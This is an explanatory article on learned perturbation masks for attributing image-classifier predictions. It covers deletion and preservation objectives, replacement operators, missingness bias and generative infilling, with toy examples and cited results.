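# Learned Perturbation Masks for Explaining Neural Networks

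## What a learned perturbation mask is

A learned perturbation mask explains a single prediction by a neural network. It marks a small part of the input, such as a dog's face in a photograph, so that removing that part destroys the prediction or keeping it is enough to preserve the prediction. To find the mask, a computer starts from a rough guess, then repeatedly edits the input according to the mask, runs the network on the edited input, and adjusts the mask to improve the result. Researchers developed the technique on image classifiers and later extended it to time series, text and the hidden layers of networks.

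An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the brightness of every pixel, and outputs one score for each class, such as "robin" or "tennis ball". Most classifiers then turn these raw scores into probabilities with the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The target score is the output the user wants to explain, and it can be a raw score or a probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score because an optimizer can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others.

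The gradient of a score is another list with one number per pixel, giving how fast the score rises as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Software computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Gradient descent reduces a quantity by repeatedly computing its gradient and taking a short step in the direction that lowers the quantity fastest. Training uses this method to adjust a network's weights, while a mask search uses it to adjust the mask and keeps the weights fixed.

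Learned masks are one approach to attribution, which *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) defines as finding which parts of an input are most responsible for a model's output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses the word more narrowly, for methods that give every feature a numerical share of the influence. It classes learned masks as feature selection, which returns a set of influential features. The difference is easy to forget when a mask is displayed as a coloured heatmap, but a mask value of 0.7 does not mean that the pixel had 70% of the influence.

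### The mask and the composite image

The mask *m* holds one value from 0 to 1 for every feature, where 1 means keep and 0 means remove. Most networks need a complete input, so removing a pixel really means putting something else in its place. Let *x* be the original image and *r* a replacement image of the same size, which might be plain grey, random noise or a blurred copy of *x*. The network then receives the composite

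*m*·*x* + (1 − *m*)·*r*

where the dot stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

For example, a four-pixel image *x* = (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0.4), with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, can be blended with a mid-grey replacement, 0.5 everywhere, using the mask (1, 0, 0.5, 0). The first pixel stays at 0.8, and the second and fourth become 0.5. The third is an equal mix of the original and the replacement, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. The
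 classifier's output is then examined on the composite, (0.8, 0.5, 0.55, 0.5).

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) used this formula for constant-colour and noise replacements. Later work on learned masks took the paper's method as its starting point.

### Why mask values vary between 0 and 1

Trying every region to find the smallest one that matters is feasible only for very small inputs, because there are 2ⁿ ways to keep some of *n* features and remove the rest. Four pixels give 2⁴ = 16 possibilities, which a computer can check at once. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and the number of possible regions has more than 15,000 digits. Even a coarser grid leaves too many regions to try. The masks that Fong and Vedaldi learned for the image classifier GoogLeNet had only 28 by 28 cells, which still allows about 10²³⁶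 regions. Covert and colleagues note that fixing the size of the region in advance doesn't make an exact search feasible either, because the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *n* also grows very quickly.

Removing features one at a time takes only *n* runs of the network, but it goes wrong when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and either would be enough for the label "dog". Hiding either dog alone leaves the score high, so the method would rate both as unimportant.

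Learned masks avoid the count by allowing every value between 0 and 1, a move that mathematicians call a continuous relaxation. A mask value can now change by a little, the composite changes by a little, and so does the score. The score therefore has a gradient with respect to the mask. Writing *f* for the target score and *z* for the composite, the chain rule gives its entry for pixel *i*:

∂*f*/∂*m*ᵢ = (∂*f*/∂*z*ᵢ) × (*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)

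This is the sensitivity of the score to that pixel, multiplied by the difference between the original pixel and its replacement. One backward pass computes the entry for every pixel with all the other pixels in their current, partly removed state, so the search can account for regions that act together. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 steps per image, far fewer than 10²³⁶.

Optimizing a relaxed mask by gradient descent has two drawbacks. Gradient descent is a local search, so it can stop at a mask that is better than similar masks but worse than a very different one, and the procedure provides no check for this. Fractional values are also hard to interpret, because a pixel at 0.5 is only partly present, and a network may respond to a half-faded object in a way that neither extreme would predict. Fong and colleagues also relax the mask, but they shape the optimization so that the final values are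 close to 0 or 1.

### Why the plain gradient is not enough

A search of several hundred steps needs some justification, because a single backward sweep already gives a number for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues had proposed using just that one sweep. Their saliency map shows the magnitude of the gradient at each pixel, taking the largest of the three colour channels. They reasoned that the network is roughly linear close to a given image, and that in a linear function the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is for the class. The maps were informative enough to locate objects without any training on object positions. Their error rate was 46.4% in the 2013 localization challenge on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which did train on positions.

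Fong and Vedaldi drew the opposite lesson from the same linear case. A linear classifier computes *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Its gradient is *w*, which does not depend on the image *x*. The saliency map is therefore identical for a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a blank wall, so it describes the classifier but does not show what mattered in either image.

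We can illustrate this with the four-pixel image from above (image A), a second image, and a classifier with weights (2, 5, 1, 0) and *b* = 0.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, same for both images | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Image A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight × brightness, image A | 1.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Image B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight × brightness, image B | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

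In image A, pixel 1 contributes nearly three quarters of the score of 2.2, while pixel 2 is black and contributes nothing. Yet pixel 2 is the most important pixel in both images when importance is measured by the gradient.

The trouble, on Fong and Vedaldi's diagnosis, is that the gradient measures the effect of arbitrary small changes to the input, and in a linear function those have the same effect wherever one starts. Saliency concerns a specific kind of change, the deletion of something that is there. So they modelled deletion as multiplying the image by a mask, and took the gradient with respect to the mask. For the linear classifier, starting from a mask of all ones, the result is *w*·*x* taken pixel by pixel: the "weight × brightness" rows of the table. It is large only where the weight and the image are both large. (This is the chain-rule formula above with a black replacement, *r*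 = 0.)

In a deep network the gradient depends on the image, so the argument applies only partly. Fong and Vedaldi hold that the problem is smaller but remains, and that it can explain why gradient maps of real networks look diffuse, with strong responses in irrelevant places. They support this with a handful of example maps, which are only suggestive. Multiplying the gradient by the image would not solve the problem either, since the result is still one local measurement at the original image. Their method repeats the measurement as the mask changes, so it captures the network's behaviour some distance from that image.

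### Removal methods before 2017

Deleting parts of an input to see how the output changes was already an established idea. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel, so inspecting that feature alone would have been misleading. Because the square has a fixed shape and covers only one place at a time, the method is open to the two-dogs problem.

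In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) divided a photograph of a scene into segments, then repeatedly deleted the segment whose loss lowered the correct class's score least, until the network misclassified the image. The remaining segments were approximately the minimum the network needed to recognize the scene. On images in which people had outlined the objects, the bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Because this greedy search tests each deletion with the earlier segments already gone, it captures some joint effects. However, it never restores a segment, and it can't isolate a region smaller than a segment.

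The optimization came from a different line of work. In *Look and Think Twice*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2015) built "feedback networks", which have an extra on/off gate behind each rectifier (a unit that sets negative signals to zero) in the hidden layers. They wanted the fewest open gates that would still give a chosen class a high score. With strictly on/off gates this problem is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody expects an efficient exact method. They therefore let the gates take values between 0 and 1, penalized the sum of those values, and followed the gradient for 10 to 50 iterations.

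Cao and colleagues' method has most of the elements of a learned mask, but its gates sit inside the network and don't form an image. They had to compute an image gradient afterwards to show what the gates had selected. Fong and Vedaldi applied the mask to the image itself, so anyone can look at the edited image and run the network on it again, and the network needs no extra layers.

### Adversarial examples

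An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a network give the wrong answer. An optimizer, usually using the network's gradients, chooses the change because it disrupts the network's output so much.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced it to simple arithmetic. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, changing every input by a tiny amount in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by that amount times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. That sum grows with the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so if the weights average 0.01 in magnitude, changing each value by 0.007 raises the score by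 more than 10. Goodfellow and colleagues used a change of the same size to alter GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph, with no visible difference.

Untrained networks can have this weakness too. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that under certain conditions on depth, width and smoothness, one step of gradient descent flips the decision of a randomly weighted convolutional network with probability at least 95%.

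A mask search also follows the network's gradients towards a large change in the score. Without constraints, it tends to find adversarial artifacts, which are mask patterns that change the score without marking any evidence. Much of the design of mask methods is meant to prevent these artifacts.

### What the user has to choose

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should state the ones behind it. Their survey mostly covers methods that divide credit among features, but the advice applies equally to masks, because two people can explain the same prediction of the same network and get different masks without either making a mistake.

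Masks can differ partly because they are learned with different objectives. The deletion objective is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the target score drop sharply, while the preservation objective is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is removed. In the photograph with two dogs, a deletion mask has to remove both dogs, but a preservation mask can keep only one.

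The choice of replacement value can change the result as much as the choice of objective. In the four-pixel example, the second pixel of image A is black, so replacing it with black leaves the score at 2.2, while replacing it with mid-grey raises the score by 5 × 0.5, to 4.7. "Removing" the pixel with mid-grey therefore adds evidence for the class.

Methods also limit the mask, chiefly its area and how ragged its outline can be. Meaningful perturbation, the 2017 method, penalizes large areas and ragged outlines. Extremal perturbation, which Fong and colleagues introduced in 2019, fixes the area in advance and searches for the smooth mask of that size with the greatest effect.

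The last choice is how to check the result. A low score on the composite shows only that the optimizer succeeded, and an adversarial artifact would score just as low. A more informative test changes something the search relied on, for example by applying the finished mask with a replacement the optimizer never used.

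## Deleting, preserving, or doing both

The deletion and preservation objectives both weigh a target score against the size of the selected region. Let *z*(*m*) be the composite image that a mask *m* produces, and *f*(*z*(*m*)) its target score. For deletion, Fong and Vedaldi minimize

λ·Σ(1 − *m*ᵢ) + *f*(*z*(*m*))

and for preservation they minimize

λ·Σ*m*ᵢ − *f*(*z*(*m*))

The sum in the deletion formula measures how much the mask removes, and the sum in the preservation formula measures how much it keeps. λ is the penalty per pixel, so deleting a pixel is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than λ. A mask value of 1 means "keep" in both formulas, so the evidence is where a deletion mask is close to 0 and where a preservation mask is close to 1.

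A hybrid objective does both jobs with one mask. Fong and colleagues write it as maximizing

*f*(*z*(*m*)) − *f*(*z*(1 − *m*))

Here *m* keeps the selected region and hides everything else, while the inverted mask 1 − *m* does the opposite, so every step runs the network on two composites. An earlier version comes from Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. With a probability as the target score, they minimize

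−log *f*(*z*(*m*)) + 5·*f*(*z*(1 − *m*))^0.3

plus penalties on area and roughness. The logarithm makes it very costly for the kept region to lose the class. The exponent of 0.3 maintains the pressure on the other composite even when its probability is already low, since 0.01 to the power 0.3 is still about 0.25.

Dabkowski and Gal wanted a region that was as informative as possible. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) also gives a practical reason for combining deletion and preservation. Masks from I-GOS, a deletion-only method, tended to break the features the network used without covering them, so the network couldn't recognize the object from the selected region alone. Its successor, iGOS++, added a preservation term.

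### Necessary and sufficient evidence

A preservation mask marks sufficient evidence, a region that is enough for the prediction by itself. It is only partly right to say that a deletion mask marks necessary evidence, as two toy models show.

Suppose two networks are shown an image containing two pieces of evidence for an object, A and B, each covering a tenth of the picture. A network's score is 1 if it recognizes the object and 0 if it doesn't. The first network can recognize the object from either piece alone, while the second needs both.

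| | Either piece suffices | The network needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Score with A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only one piece | 1 | 0 |
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest preserving region | A, or B | A and B |
| Smallest deleting region | A and B | A, or B |
| Best hybrid region | A and B | A and B |

Suppose the network's score is 1 if either of two pieces of a picture is visible and 0 if neither is, and the area penalty is 1 for the whole picture and 0.1 for each piece. Lower values are better for both objectives. The preservation objective is 0 for keeping nothing, −0.9 for keeping one piece and −0.8 for keeping both, so the best mask keeps one piece. The deletion objective is 1 for removing nothing, 1.1 for removing one piece and 0.2 for removing both, so the best mask removes both.

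In the either-suffices model, the deletion mask covers both A and B, although neither is necessary as long as the other remains. In the other model, the mask covers A but leaves out B, which is just as necessary. A deletion mask can therefore include unnecessary pieces and omit necessary ones.

The hybrid mask covers all the evidence in both models, so it can't show whether each piece is enough on its own or the network needs them together. Running deletion and preservation separately can distinguish these cases. If the preserving region is much smaller than the deleting region, the image probably contains alternative pieces of evidence. If it is much larger, the network probably needs several pieces together.

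The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. In a picture that GoogLeNet labels "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's deletion mask marks a spoon and not the jar of sauce, and editing the image by hand confirmed that hiding the spoon lowers the score more than hiding the jar. They describe the spoon and similar regions as "minimally sufficient parts", which is true if it means that hiding them is sufficient to suppress the label. Only a preservation test can show whether the network would predict "chocolate sauce" from the spoon alone.

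These are also causal claims, since they rest on editing an image and observing the score. In logic, if *x* is necessary for *y*, then *y* is sufficient for *x*. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this does not hold for necessary and sufficient causes.

Formal logic also has a stricter notion of sufficiency. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) discusses "abductive explanations" (prime implicants), which are minimal sets of features that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A preservation mask is tested much less strictly, because the search tries only one or a few replacements for the hidden pixels.

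If restoring pixels never lowers the score, every preserving region must overlap every deleting region. Otherwise, removing the deleting region would leave the preserving region intact, and the score would have to be both low and high. Restoring pixels does sometimes lower the score in real networks. In a porcupine photograph that Fong and colleagues tested, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image.

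### Repeated objects and spare evidence

Photographs with several instances of an object behave like the either-suffices model. Dabkowski and Gal ran both kinds of search on a photograph of seals. The preserving region was very small and showed only part of one seal, including whiskers, yet it was enough for the classifier to predict "seal" with over 90% confidence. They remark that even a person would struggle to recognize the animal from this region. The deleting region was much larger because it had to remove the evidence for all the seals.

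Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) give more examples in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, where their method, SEAMS, learns preservation masks. They show fourteen photographs with repeated objects, such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors. The SEAMS masks cover one object or a few and leave the rest unmarked, while DAVE, a gradient-based method, highlights all of them. Trędowicz and colleagues correctly say that SEAMS leaves objects unmarked because of its objective, not because it fails to find them. Users need to know this, because on a medical scan with three lesions, a preservation mask might mark only one.

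The alternatives can also be different parts of one object. Li describes a photograph of a school bus in which one small patch is enough for a confident classification. But removing that patch doesn't reduce the confidence, apparently because the rest of the bus contains enough evidence.

Sometimes the redundant evidence lies outside the object. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler et al., 2019) applied deletion to pictures of hockey pucks and ping-pong balls. GoogLeNet's label changed only when the mask also removed pixels from the players and their equipment, because the network had learned that pucks and players appear together. A preservation mask could have kept only the puck, without revealing this bias.

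### Starting from a full or an empty mask

The search also needs a starting mask. Wagner and colleagues combine the two objectives with two starting masks to get four variants, which they call games.

| | Start from a full mask (all 1) | Start from an empty mask (all 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the score high | Preservation: remove pixels that don't matter | Generation: add evidence for the class |
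| Make the score low | Deletion: remove evidence for the class | Repression: add back everything except the evidence |

In Wagner and colleagues' examples for GoogLeNet, the choice of objective changed the finished explanation, while the starting point made little visible difference. Deletion and repression marked fewer pixels than preservation and generation. They suggest that this is because a small change can switch the network's output from one breed of dog to another, whereas getting it to output a particular breed takes a good deal of evidence. This resembles the toy model in which the network needs both pieces.

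The seals gave the opposite result, with a deleting region far larger than the preserving one. The difference probably comes from the images and from how far the score had to fall. Wagner and colleagues lower the penalty on each pixel in steps and stop as soon as a different class scores highest. That may require deleting only a few pixels when a similar breed already scores almost as high, while removing all sign of a group of seals requires deleting many more.

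Deletion also usually needed the fewest iterations, because it leaves most of the mask at 1, while preservation has to change most of it. Wagner and colleagues don't give iteration counts, so the size of the advantage is unclear. They also warn that searches from an empty mask are particularly prone to adversarial artifacts, and all their results use a defence against these.

The toy models show another way the starting point can matter. Let *a* and *b* be the mask values of pieces A and B. A smooth version of the either-suffices model is *f* = *a* + *b* − *ab*, whose slope with respect to *a* is 1 − *b*. With a full mask, *b* is 1 and the slope is zero. Fading one piece slightly therefore has no effect while the other is fully visible, so a deletion search that starts from an exactly full mask never changes it.

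For the model that needs both pieces, *f* = *ab* and the slope is *b*. This time the slope is zero at the empty mask, so generation gets stuck. Wagner and colleagues start the mask at random values between 0.99 and 1, or between 0 and 0.01, to make the optimization more stable. In the toy models, this noise would also create a small slope. Fong and Vedaldi avoid both extremes by starting with the smallest central circle of blur that suppresses the score by 99%.

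### How the target score changes the answer

The same objective can give different masks for different target scores, partly because a probability also depends on the competing classes. Suppose a network with only two classes gives "dog" a raw score of 6 and "ball" a raw score of 4. The softmax then gives "dog" a probability of 0.88. If hiding the ball lowers the raw score for "ball" to 1, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.993, although its raw score is still 6. Hiding the ball therefore improves the target score in a preservation search that uses the probability, but not in one that uses the raw score.

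Probabilities also saturate. If showing a second dog raises the raw score from 6 to 9, the probability rises only from 0.993 to 0.9997, which may not justify the extra area. Fong and colleagues use the raw score, which increases substantially with the second dog. They found that their masks included evidence from several animals as the permitted area grew, for example in a photograph of impalas.

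A mask's target can be a network's representation of the image instead of a class. A vision transformer, for example, cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Many vision transformers add a CLS token, which collects information about the whole image for the final classification. Its list of numbers, called an embedding, summarizes the image without referring to any one class. A mask can be trained to keep this embedding, or all the patch tokens, close to their original values.

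SEAMS handles all these targets by minimizing the squared difference between the network's output on the composite and its output on the original. This differs slightly from Fong and Vedaldi's preservation objective, which rewards any increase in the score. The squared difference also penalizes a composite that makes the network more confident than the original does.

Trędowicz and colleagues compared three targets to preserve, using ten images and a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16. Preserving a class probability took fewer pixels than preserving a representation of the whole image. The average mask budget, roughly the share of pixels kept, was 1.7% for the class probability, 6.3% for the patch tokens and 8.6% for the CLS embedding.

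The clearest example from Trędowicz and colleagues is a photograph of an ice-cream sundae with chocolate sauce. The network gives "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. They ran the search once for each class, changing only the target. The "ice cream" mask covered the white scoop at the bottom of the glass (a budget of 1.6%), and the "chocolate sauce" mask covered the brown drizzle (1.4%). When they preserved the CLS embedding instead, the mask covered both foods, with a budget of 10.5%. The example shows that a mask explains a chosen output rather than the photograph as such, though it is only one image, and a convenient one because the two foods are in different places.

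### Several valid masks for one prediction

Even with the objective and the target fixed, more than one mask can be correct. In the either-suffices model, A and B are equally good preservation masks. Which one the search finds depends on details such as the starting point.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for such alternatives in ImageNet photographs. They divided each image into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets that kept at least 90% of the original confidence of the image classifier VGGNet. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough. In one photograph of a goldfinch, VGGNet could confidently predict "goldfinch" from any one of three different regions. Shitole and colleagues describe such a prediction as an OR of ANDs, meaning that the network needs every patch in at least one of the sets. By the overlap rule, a deletion mask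 would have to damage all three regions.

In a later look back at the same project, Li reports that about 30% of the images had more than one explanation when two explanations were allowed to share one patch. The figure depends on the patch size, the 90% threshold and how thorough the search was, so it is best taken as a sign that alternative explanations are common.

Learned masks can find alternatives too, if each new mask has to avoid the earlier ones. Byra and Skibbe (2025) use a small neural network to produce each mask in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*. After finding one mask, they train a new network with an added penalty on overlap, which is 0 when the new mask avoids the old one entirely and 1 when the two coincide. They then merge the masks found so far and repeat.

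The test used 752 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects and the classifier ResNet-50. Precision is the share of the mask that falls inside the object's outline. A mask counts as a hit if its precision is above 0.5.

| | Average precision | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| First mask | 0.68 | 72% |
| Second mask | 0.42 | 42% |
| Third mask | 0.30 | 24% |

Later masks increasingly fell on the edge of the object or outside it. In a photograph of a boat, the five masks covered parts of the boat, water and sky. Byra and Skibbe conclude that the network associates "boat" with the usual surroundings of boats. The fifth mask covered sky and water together, and they suggest that the network may compare the two, but a single picture is weak evidence for that.

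Precision may have fallen because the network really uses the background as spare evidence, or because the penalty pushed the search off the object and it found only weak evidence there. The averages can't distinguish these explanations because they show where the masks fall but not how much of the class probability each one preserves. Byra and Skibbe also found that the first masks were not unique, since changing the random starting weights of the mask network could produce plausible masks that didn't overlap at all.

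SEAMS looks more stable, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 between masks from repeated runs on the same network. But every run starts from the same uniform mask, and the random seed changes only the distortions applied to the image during the search. The high agreement therefore shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it doesn't rule out other masks that work just as well.

### What a single mask can establish

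Anyone can run the network on the composite to check that the region a preservation mask keeps is enough to maintain the score. A local search may have missed a smaller region that would also be enough, so the mask's size is only an upper limit on how much evidence the network needs. The hidden pixels are not necessarily irrelevant, since they may contain another region that would have worked equally well.

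A successful deletion mask shows that the rest of the input wasn't enough to maintain the network's score. The deleted region may contain several features, any one of which would have been enough to maintain it, or only one of several features that are all required.

The result also applies to only one network. Trędowicz and colleagues compared masks for the same images on ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, and found a correlation of only about 0.3, far below the agreement between repeated runs on either network.

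Showing a single region can leave users with a poor idea of what the network will do. Li describes a study in which people predicted how a classifier would respond to partly hidden images that had several explanations. Single heatmaps did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation, and average accuracy was slightly lower. Diagrams that showed several sufficient regions, and what happened when patches were missing, raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, though people took about 70% longer to answer.

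Finally, the claim that a mask is sufficient depends on what replaces the deleted parts of the input. Trędowicz and colleagues describe their masks as sufficient only together with the blurred and distorted material that surrounded them during the search.

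## What to put in place of the removed pixels

A mask marks where to remove content, and the perturbation operator determines what replaces it. Taking an object out of a real scene would reveal whatever was behind it, but a photograph doesn't record that. Fong and Vedaldi wanted their edits to look like plausible photographs, but settled for three simple substitutes: a constant colour, random noise and blur.

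### The three basic operators

Let *x*(*u*) be the original value of pixel *u* and *m*(*u*) its mask value. Constant colours and noise use the composite formula from the first section, while blur needs a formula of its own:

- constant: *m*(*u*)·*x*(*u*) + (1 − *m*(*u*))·*μ*
- noise: *m*(*u*)·*x*(*u*) + (1 − *m*(*u*))·*η*(*u*)
- blur: an average of the pixels around *u*, with Gaussian weights of width *σ*₀·(1 − *m*(*u*))

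Here *μ* is an average colour, *η*(*u*) is a separate random draw for each pixel, and *σ*₀ is the maximum blur width, which Fong and Vedaldi set to 10 pixels. The 2017 paper gives the width as *σ*₀·*m*(*u*), but that would blur the pixels the mask is meant to keep. Using *σ*₀·(1 − *m*(*u*)) instead gives kept pixels a width of 0, so they stay sharp, and fully removed pixels a width of *σ*₀.

Later methods often use the composite formula for blur as well, blending the original image with a single, fully blurred copy instead of varying the blur width. The two versions give the same result at mask values of 0 and 1 but differ in between. At 0.5, varying the width gives a milder blur of width 5, while blending averages the sharp and fully blurred images, so fine edges survive at reduced contrast.

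### What each operator leaves behind and adds

A constant colour removes all the detail inside a region but creates a sharp edge around it. If the mask follows the outline of a bird, filling it with grey leaves a bird-shaped silhouette. Noise creates the same edge and adds speckle. Sharp contrasts also make it easier for the mask search to produce adversarial artifacts. Blur avoids hard edges but keeps colour and coarse layout, so a blurred lawn is still a green band across the bottom of the picture.

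Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how much evidence of an object remains after replacing its pixels. They replaced the whole bird in each of 1,000 photographs and tested whether the classifier Inception-v3 could still identify the species. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the original photographs, 26.4% with the bird blurred, 13.3% with it greyed out, and 4.4% with noise in its place.

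Across 2,000 photographs, blurring the entire image still left the network with an average confidence of 0.32 in the original class. For some images, then, a deletion search can blur every pixel without removing all the evidence for the class.

Wagner and colleagues chose the average grey of the training data for a similar reason. A plain grey image contains little information, so the network spreads its probability over many classes, whereas a blurred copy usually produces a more confident prediction. They also found the pictures made with grey the most pleasing.

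### When the object matches its replacement

In the chain-rule formula from the first section, the gradient for each pixel contains the factor *x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ, the difference between the original pixel and its replacement. If the two are equal, the mask has no effect on that pixel and the gradient is zero. A search that paints removed pixels black therefore gets no gradient from a black cat. Blur has the same problem with evenly coloured objects. The middle of a white plate averages to the same white, so only the rim changes.

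The choice of replacement can hide one kind of evidence while exposing another. In an image of a white digit on a black background, replacing pixels with black erases strokes but leaves the background unchanged. The gaps on the left of a 3 distinguish it from an 8, but a mask that replaces pixels with black can never identify them as evidence. A white replacement could fill those gaps, but it would have no effect on the strokes.

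Trying more colours does not always help. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tested eight colour rules with LIME, a method that hides random sets of image segments and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. The rules included black, the average colour of the image and the average colour of the neighbouring segments. On a photograph of a band-aid, LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important segment under any of the eight rules. This is a single image, chosen because LIME's default had failed on it, but the two causes they name also apply to masks. The replacement can resemble the object, and the outline of the hole can reveal the object.

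### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar image

An off-manifold input is one unlike anything the model was trained on, such as a photograph with a grey hole in it. Training doesn't determine how a network should respond to such an image, so when the score drops, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the hole itself.

Agarwal and Nguyen give an example with an image of a freight car. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered the freight-car probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out segments of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. A naive reader would conclude that the background is more important than the car.

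The effect is also visible in averages. When they slid a grey square across 1,000 photographs, the probability changed by 0.09 on average even at positions outside the box around the object. When they filled the square with plausible scenery instead, the change was 0.04. They also collected 100,000 greyed-out images that LIME made from 200 photographs. For about a fifth of these images, the network's top label was jigsaw puzzle, maze, or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom).

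In the bird experiment, the classifier recognized the fewest birds when noise replaced the removed pixels, but accuracy alone can't show whether noise removed the most evidence or confused the classifier the most.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this confusion and studied it systematically in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed increasing numbers of patches. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and deleted the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer. A transformer accepts any number of tokens, and each token carries its own position, so the network can process the remaining patches without anything in the gaps.

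When half of each image was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, the new labels had little to do with the original ones. ViT-S's predictions stayed the same much longer, and when they changed, the new class tended to be related to the original.

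This comparison changes the network and the removal method at the same time, so Jain and colleagues also painted patches black for ViT-S. ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further, so both factors matter. For ResNet-50, replacing black with the average colour, a random colour or random pixels gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias without eliminating it, although a person could still roughly make out what was in a fully blurred image.

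However, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) shows examples in which deleting, blurring or averaging randomly scattered pixels changes the prediction of a vision transformer as well as a ResNet, even though most of the picture is still visible. The transformer may lose its advantage here because scattered removal damages many patches at once.

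The bias also affects explanations. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours, the top-ranked patches for one colour agreed with those for another hardly more than random choices would. They also learned deletion masks in the style of Fong and Vedaldi, with black as the replacement, then blacked out the patches each mask ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. The learned masks did no better than a random ranking. This is limited evidence against the masks, because the test uses black patches too. If any black patch can flip the prediction, the test can't distinguish a good mask from a useless one.

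Dropping tokens would be an attractive way to remove pixels with a learned mask, but a token is either present or absent, and gradient descent needs mask values in between. Jain and colleagues therefore could not use gradient descent to learn masks that drop tokens.

### Filling the gap with plausible content

Generative infilling uses a second network, trained to complete photographs with missing parts, to fill the hole with believable content. The justification comes from probability theory. The probability of a class given the visible pixels is the average of the classifier's output over everything that could be in the hole, weighted by how likely each possibility is given those pixels. Covert and colleagues argue that taking this average is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard rules of probability. An infiller approximates the average by drawing samples.

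Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, built this into a mask search called FIDO. An infiller has to know which pixels are missing, and a half-faded pixel is neither missing nor present. FIDO therefore learns a probability of being kept for each pixel. At every step it draws a batch of on/off masks *z* from these probabilities, fills the holes, and runs the classifier on the results. For preservation it minimizes the average of

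λ·Σ*z*ᵢ − *s*(*z*)

where *s* is the log-odds of the class, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), on the infilled image. (The paper's printed formulas put the area penalty on the opposite set of pixels.) A smooth approximation to the random draws supplies the gradient. The search takes 300 steps, or about a minute per image on one graphics card.

Chang and colleagues ran the same search with six replacements and compared the masks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For the crop score, they cut out the smallest rectangle around each mask, enlarged it, and ran the classifier on it. The score is the logarithm of the rectangle's share of the image (shares below 0.05 count as 0.05) minus the logarithm of the class probability. Lower scores are better. The crop score involves no replacement, so it doesn't automatically favour any of the six. Localization error is the share of images in which the rectangle fails to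 match a human-drawn box around the object.

| Replacement during the search | Crop score | Localization error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Infilling, variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Infilling, CA-GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |

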